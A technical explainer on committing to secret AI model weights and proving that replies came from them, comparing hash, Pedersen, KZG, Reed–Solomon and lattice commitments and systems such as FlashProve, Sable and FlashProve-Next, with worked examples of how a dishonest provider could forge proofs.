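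It also makes sense to commit to the same weights with SHA-256, using a random value to keep them hidden. If someone later breaks Poseidon, the older SHA-256 commitment still binds the developer to the original model. It protects others from a dishonest developer only if someone has confirmed that both commitments are to the same weights. An auditor with access to the weights can check this with about a day of computing, or the developer can prove it once with a system like Flock.

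The confirmation should come early, because a link to SHA-256 made after an attack is public would not show which model the developer originally committed to. If a future attack produces only collisions, honest older commitments would remain binding, since opening one to a different model requires finding a second preimage. But outsiders can't tell which commitments were honest, because they don't know when the developer first learned of the attack.

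## Committing to weights that stay secret

Besides using a strong hash function, a developer who commits to weights has to keep them hidden, support later proofs about them, and do both while a service answers millions of requests. According to *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026), a verifier who accepts a proof about a reply learns that there are weights that open the commitment and make the declared architecture produce that reply. The proof is worthless if the developer can open the commitment to two different models. A binding commitment prevents this, but it doesn't ensure that the weights are useful, because a developer can commit to a model that consists mostly of zeros.

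### A salted hash

The simplest commitment is com = SHA-256(ρ ‖ W), where W is the weight file and ρ is a random 256-bit salt that the developer stores with the weights. A plain digest of W binds the developer equally well but doesn't hide which model W is.

Suppose a start-up sells access to a model it calls proprietary and publishes the plain digest of its weights. Many public weight files have published digests, so a customer can look for a match without downloading any weights. If the start-up converted a public file to another format, the customer can apply the usual conversions to public files and hash the results. At 70 seconds for each 140-gigabyte file, one processor core could test 10,000 candidates in about eight days.

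This kind of test is useful when the weights are openly published. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system for open models that uses an unsalted commitment, so anyone can recompute the commitment from the published files.

A salt prevents the test only if it is too long to guess. With a 32-bit salt at the end of the file, the customer could hash each candidate once and then finish the hash with each of the four billion possible salts, which takes a graphics card seconds. Each commitment also needs a fresh salt. If the developer uses the same salt twice for the same weights, the commitments match and reveal that two products share a model.

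Each block in a Merkle tree needs its own salt, because opening one block reveals the digests of its neighbours. Without salts, an outsider could recognise unchanged blocks by their digests if the secret model is a fine-tuned version of a public one.

An auditor should demand the commitment before revealing any questions, so that the developer can't tailor the model to them. Luck and colleagues note that the auditor can also sign the commitment to show customers which model passed.

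Opening a salted hash reveals the whole model, and any proof about the weights has to include the hashing. Other commitments use algebra to make such proofs easier, but the algebra also creates new ways to cheat.

### Pedersen commitments

A Pedersen commitment uses two elements g and h of a group, usually points on an elliptic curve, in which nobody can feasibly compute discrete logarithms. To commit to a number m, the developer picks a random r and publishes

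C = g^m · h^r.

Since h = g^x for some x, C = g^(m + xr). For every other number m′, exactly one r′ gives the same C. Nobody can therefore learn anything about m from C, even with unlimited computing power.

The existence of those other openings does no harm as long as nobody can find them, which depends on x staying unknown. A developer who knows x can solve m + xr = m′ + xr′ for the new random value:

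r′ = r + (m − m′)/x,

where the division is modulo the number of elements in the group, a prime.

The powers of 2 modulo 23 give a small example. There are 11 of them, so exponents work modulo 11. With g = 2 and x = 3, h = 2^3 = 8. The developer commits to m = 5 with r = 4. The combined exponent is 5 + 3 × 4 = 17, which is 6 modulo 11, so C = 2^6 = 18 modulo 23. To claim later that the number was 9, the developer computes r′ = 4 + (5 − 9)/3. Dividing by 3 modulo 11 is the same as multiplying by 4, so r′ = 4 − 16 = −12, which is 10 modulo 11. The new exponent is 9 + 3 × 10 = 39, which is also 6 modulo 11, so the commitment is still 18.

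Anyone who finds two openings of the same commitment can calculate x = (m − m′)/(r′ − r), the discrete logarithm of h. Forging is therefore exactly as hard as computing that logarithm, unless someone already knows x. A developer could choose x first and then publish h = g^x as if it were an arbitrary group element. To prevent this without a ceremony or trusted party, the parties derive h by hashing a public phrase to a point on the curve, and the auditor repeats that step.

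To commit to many weights, the developer uses one group element per weight and publishes C = g₁^w₁ · g₂^w₂ ⋯ gₙ^wₙ · h^r, which takes 32 bytes on a common curve. A developer who knows a relation between the elements can later claim different weights for the same C. If g₂ = g₁^a, for example, raising w₂ by 1 and lowering w₁ by a leaves C unchanged. Computing C for billions of weights takes far longer than hashing them. A scheme called Hyrax arranges the weights in a square matrix and commits to each row separately, which makes later proofs easier. For 70 billion weights, the matrix has about 265,000 rows, and the commitments take 8.5 megabytes. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists zkGPT, which proved replies from the small model GPT-2, among the systems that use Hyrax.

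Multiplying two Pedersen commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their contents. Multiplying a commitment by h^s changes its random value but not its content, so a developer can give each proof a fresh-looking commitment to the same weights.

### KZG commitments

KZG, named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, treats the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial f and evaluates it at a point τ that nobody is supposed to know. It resembles the checksum f(r) at a random point r, which anyone who knows r in advance can forge. A one-time setup publishes the curve points G, τG, τ²G and so on, where aG means adding G to itself a times. Anyone can then multiply each point by the matching weight and add the results to get C = f(τ)G, without learning τ.

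The developer can later prove the value y of the polynomial at any point z. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, set out the steps for a version in which the data are values of f at fixed points. If f(z) = y, then X − z divides f(X) − y without remainder. The developer computes the quotient q(X) = (f(X) − y)/(X − z) and sends the single point π = q(τ)G as the proof. A pairing, a function that lets the verifier multiply two numbers hidden in curve points, then confirms that

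f(τ) − y = q(τ) · (τ − z).

For a false y, the division leaves a remainder. The published points then don't help the developer compute a proof, because that would require dividing by τ − z. Someone who knows τ can simply do the division. For any false value y, the proof

π = ((f(τ) − y)/(τ − z))G

satisfies the verifier's equation.

With weights (5, 9, 2) and arithmetic modulo 101, the polynomial is f(X) = 5 + 9X + 2X². Let τ = 10, so f(τ) = 295 = 93. The true value at z = 1 is 16, the quotient is 2X + 11, and its value at τ is 31. The check succeeds because 93 − 16 = 77 and 31 × 9 = 279 = 77. A forger claiming y = 50 needs the quotient's value at τ to be (93 − 50)/9 = 43/9 = 16. This check also succeeds, because 16 × 9 = 144 = 43.

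The forger doesn't need the weights, because π also equals (C − yG)/(τ − z). Anyone who knows τ can therefore forge proofs of false values for another developer's commitment. A dishonest developer who knows τ can also open the commitment to an entirely different model, as with a linear checksum.

A setup ceremony keeps τ secret by having each participant contribute a secret factor. The first participant picks a secret s₁ and publishes the points for τ = s₁. The next picks s₂ and multiplies the points by the matching powers of s₂. This continues until τ is the product of everyone's secrets. Others can check each step with pairings. If even one participant deletes their secret, nobody can reconstruct τ. Ethereum's ceremony, which ended in 2023, collected more than 140,000 contributions. A developer who runs the setup alone knows τ, so nobody else has reason to trust the resulting commitments.

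The largest setup from that ceremony covers polynomials with 32,768 coefficients. Committing to 70 billion weights with it would require about 2.1 million polynomials, and the commitments, at 48 bytes each, would take up about 100 megabytes. A setup for longer polynomials reduces that size but takes more work to create. Basic KZG also has no salt, so anyone with the setup could test whether the weights match a public model. Adding random coefficients prevents this.

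Baser and colleagues use a relative of KZG to commit to activations, the intermediate values that a model computes for a reply. They arrange the commitments in a tree with 64 branches at each node and report that checking an opening takes 12 milliseconds, compared with 17 seconds for a tree of hashes. This comparison makes hashing look worse than it is, because a proof in a 64-branch hash tree must include 63 neighbouring digests at every level, or 252 for the 16.8 million leaves in their largest test. An ordinary two-branch tree needs only 24.

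### Encoding the weights before hashing them

Another family of commitments combines a Merkle tree with a Reed–Solomon code, which adds redundancy to data. The developer again treats a row of weights as the coefficients of a polynomial, but evaluates it at public points instead of a secret one. The developer uses more points than the row has weights and puts the results, called a codeword, into a Merkle tree.

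For the weights (5, 9, 2) modulo 101, the values at the points 0 to 5 are 5, 16, 31, 50, 73 and 100. The altered weights (6, 7, 3), which pass the linear checksum described earlier, give 6, 16, 32, 54, 82 and 15. These codewords agree only at point 1. Two different polynomials of degree at most 2 can agree at no more than two points, so any change to the weights alters at least four of the six values. With millions of weights, a small change still alters a large share of the codeword, and a verifier who opens a few hundred random positions will almost certainly detect it.

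Binding depends only on the hash function, and nobody has to run a setup ceremony. But a Merkle root can also commit to a list of numbers that isn't a codeword, or even close to one, and such a commitment may not identify any weights. A developer could use some parts of the list in one proof and other parts in another, so the verifier needs evidence that the committed list is near a single codeword.

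The numbers also have to be valid weights. Solberg's security proof assumes that every committed weight lies between −127 and 127. With an open model, the verifier can check this by recomputing the commitment. Solberg suggests that the developer of a closed model prove that the weights are in this range once per release.

### Why repeated openings reveal the weights

The redundancy that exposes cheating also leaks information about the weights. In the small example, any three values determine the polynomial and therefore all three weights. Recovering the weights from a real commitment takes more openings, but a public service may provide them quickly.

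Solberg calculates how many for Sable. A column of weights has 2^23 values and a codeword of 2^24 symbols, arranged in 2^22 Merkle leaves of four. Each proof opens 153 random leaves. Some leaves come up more than once, so after T proofs an observer holds an expected fraction 1 − e^(−153T/2^22) of them. Any half of the symbols is enough to solve for the weights. The fraction reaches one half when

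T = 2^22 · ln 2 / 153 ≈ 19,000.

A service that published one proof a second would reveal its whole model in just over five hours, so Solberg recommends this version only for open models.

Random coefficients can delay the leak. If the developer adds a secret random term sX³ to the polynomial, its value at point 1 becomes 16 + s, which reveals nothing about the weights. Its value at point 2 becomes 31 + 8s. An observer who sees both values can multiply the first by 8 and subtract the second, which removes s and leaves an equation in the weights alone, 7w₀ + 6w₁ + 4w₂ = 97. One random coefficient protects one opening, and each further opening reveals another equation.

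In general, a codeword with b random coefficients can be opened at b different positions without revealing anything about the weights. Song proves that every commitment in this family eventually stops hiding the weights if its public proofs keep opening the same codeword. Fresh randomness in each proof doesn't prevent this, because the verifier still has to read the old codeword. The limit applies to the total openings across all customers, since they can pool their proofs.

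This probably explains why one FlashProve commitment lasts for about 16 million requests. Infobae and Help Net Security report the limit, and Infobae adds that Anthropic must then prepare the weights again, which takes about 39 minutes. Solberg gives a more exact limit of 688,127 batches (16,515,048 requests at 24 per batch) and attributes it to the commitment's hiding property. FlashProve uses Reed–Solomon codes and Merkle trees, so Song's result applies if its proofs open those codewords publicly. Counting the limit in batches also makes sense if all the requests in a batch share one set of openings.

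None of these accounts explicitly describes the mechanism. Anthropic might instead prepare a fixed supply of one-time random masks and use one for each batch, which would produce the same kind of limit. If the limit comes from random coefficients and each batch opened 200 positions, each codeword would need about 138 million random coefficients, which is plausible only if the codewords are very long.

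A larger service reaches the limit sooner. At FlashProve's reported 110 tokens a second, one graphics processor would take almost five years to prove 16.5 million requests of 1,024 tokens, while a thousand processors would take less than two days. When the developer reaches the limit, it publishes a new commitment. Customers then need a proof or an auditor's confirmation that the new commitment contains the same weights, because otherwise the developer could switch models at every renewal.

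### How FlashProve-Next builds its model_id

In a November 2026 preprint, Song, an independent researcher who did not co-write FlashProve, proposed a commitment without such a limit. The published value, model_id, is a single digest of the weights, their number formats, hidden prompts and the rules for choosing each word.

The construction first cuts the weight matrices into tiles of a standard size and places each tile in one row of a large matrix. Unused rows help hide how many layers the model has. FlashProve, by contrast, hides the weights but not the architecture, according to Infobae.

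The matrix has two versions. One contains the bytes that the provider deploys, and the other contains the same weights converted into whole numbers smaller than 2^22, which are easier to use in proofs. The conversion uses one scale for each row, and the scale must be as fine as the size limit allows. Otherwise a provider could round the weights coarsely during the conversion and run a model that needs less compute.

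The developer then extends each row with a Reed–Solomon code to four times its length. A column of the extended matrix contains one symbol from every row. The developer adds a 256-bit salt to each column and hashes the columns into a Merkle tree with Poseidon2. This gives a root C_W for the converted weights and a root C_raw for the deployed bytes. With another random value ς₀ and a commitment C_cfg to the prompts and settings,

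model_id = H(label, ς₀, C_W, C_raw, C_cfg),

where the label prevents confusion with other uses of the hash. If the provider changes a hidden prompt, only C_cfg and the final digest change. The salts must stay secret. If they leak, outsiders can test guesses about the model, although Song notes that the leak doesn't help the provider cheat.

A one-time setup proof shows that the deployed bytes are legal numbers in the declared format, that the whole-number version follows from them, and that the rows are close enough to valid codewords to identify one set of weights. This binds the commitment to a particular set of bytes, but proving that a server loads those bytes requires separate evidence about each reply.

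The codeword check explains the figure of 206 columns. The developer divides the matrix into blocks of rows (147 blocks for the small model Qwen3-0.6B) and first commits to the weights in every block. Only then does a hash of those commitments select 206 random columns, which the proof compares with the correct encoding. Suppose at least 30% of the columns contain an error. A random column misses the errors with probability at most 0.7, and all 206 miss them with probability at most

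0.7^206 ≈ 2^−106.

If fewer than 30% of the columns contain errors, each row matches a codeword in more than 70% of its positions. Two different codewords in this code agree in fewer than 25% of positions, but two codewords that each matched the same row in more than 62.5% of positions would agree with each other in more than 25%. So only one codeword can match each row in more than 70% of positions, and only one set of weights is possible.

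The target is as low as 2^−106 because a provider could try many times. Song permits up to 2^64 attempts over the life of the service and wants a total failure probability of at most 2^−40, with a quarter of that available for errors of this type. Dividing a quarter of 2^−40 by 2^64 gives 2^−106. With 205 columns, the error would be slightly too large.

All blocks must share the same 206 columns. If each block had its own random selection, the calculation would guarantee only that each block was correct in 70% of the columns, which could be a different 70% for each block. For example, four blocks with errors in four different quarters of the columns would have no correct column in common. Later proofs combine rows from different blocks and check them in the same columns, so those columns must be correct in every block.

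Later proofs reveal nothing about the codeword's symbols, so the provider can use the same codeword for any number of proofs. Each proof publishes the positions of 123 selected columns, but their symbols and Merkle paths stay secret, and a zero-knowledge proof confirms that they match model_id. However, the proof has to include the hashing, which is why Song uses Poseidon2. The commitment therefore also depends on the security of that relatively new hash function.

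The design has had only limited testing. Song reports that the setup proof for Qwen3-0.6B took about an hour to generate on one graphics card and a minute to check on an ordinary processor. The extended matrices take up to 64 bytes per weight, or about 4.5 terabytes for a model with 70 billion weights. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, the setup proof for that model would take about five days on the same card. A computer has checked the arithmetic behind the 2^−106 bound, but not the rest of the written argument for the setup proof, and no program has verified that the software implements the proof correctly.

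### Linear digests and the existence of a trace

Lattice-based commitments also avoid a setup ceremony. They rest on the same short-vector problem as the lattice-based hashes described earlier and need the same precautions. Unlike those hashes, they add a random term to hide the weights. The developer publishes Aw + Br modulo q, where A and B are public random matrices, w contains the weights and r is a random list of small numbers. A commitment is usually a few kilobytes or larger.

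Song originally used a digest of this form for the trace of a reply, which lists the intermediate values of the computation. The provider commits to the trace before the proof checks a random sample. Song abandoned the design even though nobody had broken the digest.

Proving that a correct trace with the published digest exists would reveal nothing about what the provider computed, because so many correct traces share each digest. Suppose a trace has a million values, and rounding allows two acceptable versions of each. There are then 2^1,000,000 acceptable traces. Even a large digest of 55,000 bits has only 2^55,000 possible values, so on average 2^945,000 acceptable traces share each digest. A cheating provider could publish a random digest, and a correct trace that fits it would almost certainly exist.

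This doesn't help anyone find two traces with the same digest, so the digest can still be binding. A Pedersen commitment is binding even though it has a valid opening for every number, and ordinary hash digests also have many preimages. For any short digest, the proof must show that the provider knew a correct trace, not just that one exists.

If a hash behaves like a random function, a security argument can recover the whole trace from the provider's calls to the hash. The provider must have passed each part of the trace to the hash to get a valid digest, so the calls include the parts that the proof didn't sample. A linear digest is ordinary arithmetic that the provider can rearrange in many ways, so there are no such calls to examine. Recovering the trace would instead require rerunning the provider with different random questions until the answers revealed all of it. Song estimates that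 this would take about Q/ε runs, where Q is the number of attempts and ε is the permitted failure probability. At the design's standard settings, that is 2^104 runs, too many for a useful guarantee. Song's current design hashes complete values instead and allows linear digests only to save time, with no role in security.

### Which commitments would survive a quantum computer

A large quantum computer could calculate discrete logarithms quickly. For Pedersen commitments, this would reveal x and let the developer open old commitments with any model's weights. The hidden weights would remain secret, because the commitment contains no information about them. For KZG, the computer could recover τ from the published point τG. This one calculation would break every commitment that uses the same setup, however many people took part in the ceremony.

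Hash-based commitments are much less vulnerable to quantum attacks. The best known quantum search would reduce the work of finding a SHA-256 preimage from 2^256 to about 2^128, and quantum collision attacks need impractical amounts of memory. Proofs built on these commitments need a separate analysis, and Song does not claim security against a quantum attacker. No efficient quantum attack is known for the lattice problems.

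No commitment can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. In a perfectly hiding commitment, every possible model has an opening that matches, so binding depends on nobody being able to find an opening for a different model. A short commitment to a large model can't be perfectly binding even without hiding, because there are more possible models than possible commitments.

The sizes below are for 70 billion weights and leave out the proofs.

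| Scheme | Basis for binding | Setup | Published size | How binding fails | Effect of a quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salted SHA-256 | Collision resistance | None | 32 bytes | Somebody finds a collision | Small |
| Pedersen | Discrete logarithms | Group elements derived from public text | 32 bytes, or 8.5 MB with Hyrax | Somebody learns x or another relation between the elements | Binding lost, weights still hidden |
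| KZG | A related problem on curves with pairings, and a secret τ | Ceremony with at least one honest participant | 48 bytes per polynomial, about 100 MB with Ethereum's setup | Somebody learns τ | Binding lost for everyone who uses the setup |
| Reed–Solomon code and Merkle tree | Collision resistance and a check that the data are near a codeword | None | 32 bytes for one root, more with several trees | A hash collision, or a missing or faulty codeword check | Small for the commitment, proofs need separate analysis |
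| model_id | Security of Poseidon2 and the setup proof | One proof by the developer for each model | 32 bytes | A Poseidon2 collision or a false setup proof | No security claim |
| Lattice-based | Difficulty of finding short vectors | Matrices from a public seed | Kilobytes or more | Somebody finds a short solution, or the verifier accepts large entries | No efficient attack known |

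## Proving that a reply came from the committed weights

A provider can publish a commitment to one set of weights and still answer customers with another model. To rule this out, the provider has to attach to each reply a proof that others can check without seeing the weights. Researchers have built such proofs for small neural networks for years, and by late 2026 they had extended them to language models with tens or hundreds of billions of weights. The proofs still take far more computing than the replies, and most cover a slightly different model from the one a service would normally run.

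### From a request to a checked reply

The provider first publishes the commitment Com(W). A customer sends a prompt x and receives a reply y, and the provider then computes a proof π. To check it, the customer runs a program that *Hollow-LLM Attack* writes as

Verify(A, x, y, Com(W), π),

where A is the architecture. The program accepts or rejects. It needs nothing secret, so the customer can also hand the files to an auditor, who can repeat the check years later.

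The proof concerns a calculation, not a particular machine. A provider could answer with a cheaper model and run the committed one afterwards to make the proof, but this only works if the committed model gives the same reply. Song points out that it also saves nothing, because the later run costs at least as much as an honest one.

A provider can cheat on anything the statement being proved leaves out. Song lists tricks that save a provider money, including changing a hidden system prompt, dropping earlier parts of a conversation and returning a stored answer to a similar request. In Song's FlashProve-Next, the model_id covers the hidden prompts, and each statement contains a fresh number from the customer, so an old proof isn't valid for a new request.

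Some problems remain even if the statement is complete. *Hollow-LLM Attack* shows that the committed weights may contribute little to the reply. Luck and colleagues found that a model that passed an audit may behave differently in use.

Developers have their own reasons to want such proofs. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions protection against insiders and against tampering during deployment, since a changed reply would no longer match its proof.

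### Turning a layer into equations

Proof systems calculate modulo a prime p, so the provider normally starts by replacing the model's floating-point arithmetic with exact integer arithmetic. Each layer then consists of matrix products and a few other steps, such as rounding and softmax (which turns scores into proportions).

A provider can forge even a rounding step if the proof doesn't limit the range of the values. Suppose a layer has to divide 47 by 8 and keep the whole part, with arithmetic modulo 101. The provider supplies a quotient q and a remainder r, and the proof checks that 47 = 8q + r. The correct values are q = 5 and r = 7. But without a limit on q, the provider can also choose q = 69 and r = 0, because 8 × 69 = 552, which is 47 modulo 101. The proof must therefore also show that r is between 0 and 7 and q is between 0 and 11. Then 8q + r is at most 95, so if the equation holds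 modulo 101, it also holds for ordinary whole numbers.

A small prime leaves little room for error with real models. Solberg's system Sable uses the 31-bit prime KoalaBear. Summing 2^15 products of 8-bit numbers gives values near 2^29, and a sum in softmax can reach 2^30. Solberg therefore gives every step its own limits and proves that no equation can wrap around the prime.

Proof systems usually enforce such limits, and functions like softmax, with lookup tables. A table lists every permitted input with its output, and the provider shows that each pair it used is in the table. In a common method called LogUp, the provider turns each pair into a single number and the verifier picks a random α. The proof then compares two sums:

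Σ 1/(α − vᵢ) = Σ mⱼ/(α − tⱼ).

The left side has one term for each lookup vᵢ, and the right side has one for each table entry tⱼ, multiplied by mⱼ, the number of times the provider used that entry. If some vᵢ is not in the table, no term on the right matches its term, and the two sides differ for almost every α.

The one way around this is for a provider to use the same false entry p times. The entry's terms then add up to p/(α − v), which is zero modulo p, so it disappears from the sum. This takes 101 copies modulo 101 and about 2.1 billion in KoalaBear, but Solberg counts 700 billion lookups for one sequence of 16,384 tokens through the model Qwen2.5-32B. Sable therefore splits the lookups into groups of at most 2^30 and keeps a separate count for each group.

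### Checking a matrix product with sumcheck

Matrix products make up most of a language model's arithmetic. Multiplying a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix by the activations of 1,024 tokens takes about 17 billion multiplications. The sumcheck protocol, which dates from the early 1990s, lets a verifier check the result using a few dozen numbers.

For a weight matrix with rows (5, 9) and (2, 7) and an input (3, 1), the correct output, again modulo 101, is (24, 13).

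1. The verifier draws a random r and combines the two outputs with the factors 1 − r and r. With r = 2, this gives −24 + 26 = 2. Combining the rows of the matrix in the same way gives (−1, 5), so the provider now has to show that −1 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 2.
2. The provider draws a straight line through each pair of numbers. The line a(X) = −1 + 6X has the values −1 and 5 at X = 0 and X = 1, and b(X) = 3 − 2X has the values 3 and 1. The provider sends their product, g(X) = −3 + 20X − 12X². The verifier confirms that g(0) + g(1) = −3 + 5 = 2.
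3. The verifier draws a random s, here 4, and computes g(4) = −115, which is 87 modulo 101. This must equal a(4) × b(4). The verifier can work out b(4) = −5 from the input, but a(4) = 23 depends on the weights.

This last step uses the commitment. The number 23 is the sum of the four weights, each multiplied by a factor that depends only on r and s: 3 × 5 − 4 × 9 − 6 × 2 + 8 × 7. The provider proves that the committed weights give this value, much as it would prove the value of a committed polynomial at a chosen point. In a zero-knowledge system, it does so without revealing the value.

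Suppose the provider claims the output (24, 14) instead. The combined output is then −24 + 28 = 4. The provider can send the altered polynomial −2 + 20X − 12X², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. At X = 4 this polynomial gives 88, so the weights would have to give 43 instead of 23, and the commitment rules that out. The false polynomial can agree with the true one at no more than two points, so the false claim passes only if the verifier draws one of them.

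For larger matrices the verifier repeats steps 2 and 3, and each round halves the length of the sum. A sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds of three numbers each. The chance of missing an error in the 4,096 × 4,096 example, including the random combination of the outputs, is at most 46/p. For a 31-bit prime this is about one in 47 million, so a provider could get a wrong result accepted by trying many times. Sable therefore draws its questions from a larger field with about 2^124 elements.

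In a real model, the verifier knows the input only for the first layer. For every later layer, b(4) becomes a claim about the previous layer's output, and the protocol works backwards from the reply to the prompt. This also saves memory, because the provider can recompute the intermediate values and hold only one layer's worth at a time.

### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve on 2 November. Researchers from Anthropic, EPFL, MIT and StarkWare tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that each token uses only some of the weights (about 16 billion of 400 billion). According to Solberg, FlashProve builds its Merkle trees with BLAKE2b, so its commitments don't depend on Poseidon.

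FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on a single H100 graphics processor, or one 1,024-token request about every nine seconds. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's account of Anthropic's technical report. These figures make FlashProve more than 5,000 times faster, though the hardware may have differed.

The overhead is still high. Help Net Security puts it at about 72 times the GPU time of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. Ticong specifies in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the comparison is with processing a prompt. Models usually take more GPU time per token to write a reply than to read a prompt, so the multiple would probably be smaller for a service that mostly writes long replies.

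By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token, the model's first choice after a window of 1,024. An optional setting covers every token of a stored reply, but uses a looser rule that doesn't require each token to be the model's first choice. Ticong reports that this setting made no measurable difference to speed, which makes sense because the proof has to cover the calculations for the whole window anyway. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, the usual way chatbots choose their words. According to Solberg, a reply that somebody has cut short also passes as a shorter reply.

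Solberg's Sable covers the whole reply, including where it stops. It derives any random choices from a number the customer supplies, so the provider can't pick a convenient seed. But Sable doesn't hide the weights, which limits it to open models.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Main model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights |
| Hash function | BLAKE2b | BLAKE3 |
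| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Proof size | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 on one | 19 seconds on one core |
| Proving speed | 110 tokens a second on an H100 | 44 tokens a second on an RTX PRO 6000 |
| Overhead | 72 to 94 times prompt processing in vLLM | 41 to 50 times the same tokens in Sable's own engine |

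The two overheads are hard to compare because they are measured against different baselines. Solberg puts the GPU cost of a Sable proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. Proofs for a million FlashProve requests would take 19 terabytes of storage.

DeepProve, another system from 2026, is meant for customers who run a model on cloud servers they don't trust. Like Sable, it proves every token of a reply.

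Neither FlashProve nor Sable is ready for use in an ordinary chatbot. Ticong notes that FlashProve is described in its code repository as an unmaintained research artefact and that Anthropic has not announced plans to build it into its commercial services. An auditor who checks a small share of replies could tolerate the overhead more easily than a provider who must prove every reply.

### Proving a random sample of the layers

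A provider can save most of the work by proving only some of the layers calculated for each reply. It first commits to the intermediate values of every layer, and only then learns which layers it has to prove. If it learned this earlier, it could calculate those layers honestly and invent the rest.

The chance of detection depends on how many layers the provider falsifies. If a different model wrote the reply, nearly every layer is wrong and the first sample will probably reveal it. If the provider falsified only one of 64 layers and the verifier samples eight, the chance of detection is one in eight. Over 100 such replies, the chance of never catching the provider is about one in 600,000, if the provider can't retry until a sample misses the falsified layer.

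Song mentions a sampled design, SLP, that requires less computation but still proves an integer version of the model. Its prototype also drops the zero-knowledge property. Another approach leaves out most of the cryptography. The provider puts the intermediate values into a Merkle tree and opens a few of them along random paths from the output back to the input. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but it is secure only if models that behave differently also produce clearly different intermediate values.

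### The proved model and the served model

Most of these systems prove inference on an integer version of a model, while most services run a floating-point version. Ticong reports that in a test for FlashProve, none of 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference matched the integer model's top-ranked token at every position.

In FlashProve's measurements, which Solberg cites, the integer model's top-ranked token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If each token had an independent 6.8% chance of differing, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout. A failed match is therefore no evidence of cheating. FlashProve's looser rule accepts many honest replies that the strict rule would reject, but it may also accept some tokens from a similar, cheaper model.

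The provider can avoid the mismatch by serving the integer version to customers, as Solberg proposes. This lowers quality somewhat. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B ranks the same token first as the original at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is 8.3% higher. On two newer Qwen3 models, the integer version scored within 1.7 percentage points of the original on general knowledge and mathematics tests. Either way, an auditor should test the integer version, because that is the version the proofs cover.

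A provider that serves the floating-point model but proves the integer one can also leak secrets. The two versions disagree most often when two words have nearly equal scores, so an honest provider would sometimes be unable to produce a proof. Song shows that, after enough requests, an observer can learn something about the hidden activations from these failures.

### Checking samples within rounding error

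FlashProve-Next leaves the floating-point model unchanged. While the model writes a reply, the software records the inputs and outputs of each block of computation. The provider commits to these records and then proves a random sample of blocks, with blocks that require more computation more likely to be selected. The proof recalculates each sampled block's output from the recorded inputs and checks that the recorded output is within the permitted rounding error. Because every check starts from recorded inputs, rounding errors don't build up from layer to layer, and the tolerance can stay small. In Song's tests on five models, the checks didn't wrongly reject any of 1.85 million blocks of matrix products.

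The number of samples follows from a short calculation. Suppose blocks that account for at least half of the cost are wrong. Each sample misses them with probability at most 1/2, and 105 samples all miss them with probability at most 2^−105. With the 2^64 attempts that Song allows for, the total chance is at most

2^64 × 2^−105 = 2^−41.

This is half of the system's overall limit of 2^−40. FlashProve-Next divides the work into three pools and takes 105 samples from each, or 315 in total. Using three pools doesn't triple the error, because a reply that is bad in one pool still has to pass that pool's samples.

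A stricter threshold needs more samples:

| Share of bad work that the guarantee covers | Samples per pool | Total samples | Approximate proving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| At least 30% | 205 | 615 | 1.95 times |
| At least 20% | 327 | 981 | 3.1 times |
| At least 10% | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

There is no guarantee below the threshold. Song writes that at the default setting a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply. In practice, the samples would catch much of this if a single bad one is enough to spoil the proof. If 49% of a pool's work is falsified, the chance that all 105 samples miss it is about 2^−102. The chance is about one in 64,000 if 10% is falsified, and about one in three if 1% is. A provider who can make a billion attempts for each reply could hide about 18% of falsified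 work. The samples would therefore usually miss an occasional altered word but catch a wholesale switch to a cheaper model.

Some cheats save a lot of work while falsifying very little of it. For example, a provider could set the intermediate values of earlier tokens to zero from the sixth of 80 layers upwards, and later calculations on those zeros would be correct. Song estimates that this would remove about 70% of the work of processing the prompt, while only about 4% of the computation would count as bad. Nobody has measured how much worse the replies would become. Song calls such cheats exotic and excludes them from the design's goals, but a provider who has read the paper could try them.

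A provider can also save computation by ignoring earlier tokens that receive very little attention, which changes the result by less than the permitted rounding error. In Song's measurements, a provider who knew exactly which tokens to ignore could save 12 to 15% of the computation in a text of 4,096 tokens and 34 to 55% in texts four to eight times as long.

Even with sampling, the proofs are slow. One proof for Qwen3-0.6B, which has well under a billion weights, took 450 seconds of GPU time. That proof used only 153 samples, because in this mode someone outside the company supplies the random seed. Song assumes at most 2^30 attempts here and accepts a failure probability of 2^−20, which takes 51 samples per pool. Song has not finished the argument that this faster version hides everything it should.

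### Forging a proof through Fiat–Shamir

In the sumcheck example, the verifier drew r after the provider had stated the output. A proof that anyone can check later has no live verifier to draw r, so the provider calculates it as a hash of all the messages so far. This method, the Fiat–Shamir transform, is secure only if the hash covers everything the provider could otherwise change afterwards.

Suppose the software hashes the commitment and the prompt but not the output. The provider then learns that r = 2 before choosing what output to claim. The check requires only that −y₁ + 2y₂ = 2. The true output (24, 13) satisfies this equation, but so do (26, 14) and (0, 1). The provider can claim either of these false outputs and reuse the rest of the honest proof unchanged. In 2022 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed mistakes of this kind in several published proof libraries, under the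 name Frozen Heart.

The remedy is to hash the full statement and every message before a question, with a label and a length for each field. For a language model, the statement includes the architecture, settings, prompt and reply as well as the commitment. Messages after the last question can be left out, as Sable does with its final openings, so the verifier has less to hash.

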